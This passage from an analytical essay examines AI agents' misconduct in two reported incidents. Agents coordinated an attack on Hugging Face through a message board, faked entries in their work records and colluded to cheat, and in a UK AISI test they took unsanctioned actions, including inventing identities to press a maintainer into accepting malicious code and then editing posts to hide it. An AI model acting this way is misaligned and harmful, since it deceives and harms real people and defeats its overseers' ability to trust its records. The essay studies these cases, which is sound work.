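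The rules sometimes protected outsiders too. An agent that had come across a way to send email asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were closer to the groups of related emulations that Carl Shulman described in 2010 than to an economy of many different AIs. As he expected of such groups, some members helped the others by running experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That training may explain some of the cooperation, and if so, AIs trained differently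 might cooperate less.

Even copies of one model needed a way to tell which agent they were dealing with. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. One agent appears to have acted on a signature without checking it. The agents ran into the problems of identity and trust that Assadi expects, but they began to solve them within a few days.

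The threat of being caught did not keep the agents honest. They believed that a judge would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, although OpenAI used no such judge. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. All the false entries that the investigators spotted were small experiments.

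The threat did little to deter an agent with an impossible task, because the agent would fail if it obeyed the rules. Being caught would leave it no worse off, and even a 1% chance of cheating successfully was better than none. This fits Salib and Goldstein's doubts about punishment as a deterrent, but it does not test their proposal to give AIs private-law rights.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search the enormous records, so much of this evidence depends on its work. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check carefully how it classified the agents' motives. The number of messages and the breach itself are therefore much more certain than the counts of agents' motives.

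### The British government's test

Later the same month, AI agents targeted real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had given seven models a hacking exercise in 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

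In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering this and has found no resulting harm.

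| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between models somewhat supports Barnett's point that AIs will not all behave alike. But the percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used them. In their calculations about theft, Bryan Caplan and Daniel Filan treated each generation or each AI as an independent risk, but in these runs one agent's misconduct made it easier for later agents to misbehave.

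Separate agents also cooperated here, though on a much smaller scale than in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent left something useful behind and another with the same task picked it up, without either having to negotiate or verify anything.

AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and how far it thought the situation was fictional. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within the rules. Those mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the case the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without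 specific instructions.

The Decoder reported that METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. This count doesn't give a rate, because it excludes the occasions when agents could have done these things but didn't.

### Agents with something to lose

No agent in these cases had wealth to protect, but some agents on the OpenAI message board still had a chance of passing their test, and this affected what they would do for the others.

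One agent had proposed a type of experiment to help the group learn more about the scoring, and it prepared to run one itself. It called the experiment off after estimating the risk to its own task at more than 10% and judging the benefit too small. Agents that recruited volunteers looked for those that had almost used up their allotted computing, or told potential volunteers that earlier cheating had already ruined their chances. One agent hesitated because it had a great deal of computing left, and agreed only after reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero".

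Another agent had promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. The agent pressing it to go ahead argued that it had nothing left to lose and that the results would save hundreds of others. The agent that had made the promise apparently gave in, partly because it thought keeping its word was fair.

These are a handful of anecdotes, and GPT-5.6 Sol selected many of the examples that the investigators read. The anecdotes still suggest that agents weigh what they stand to lose, as Assadi assumes, and as Salib and Goldstein do. But the same agents had much less reason to hesitate over attacking Hugging Face, because joining the attack did not endanger an agent's own task as the experiments did, and the losses fell on a company that had no say on the board.
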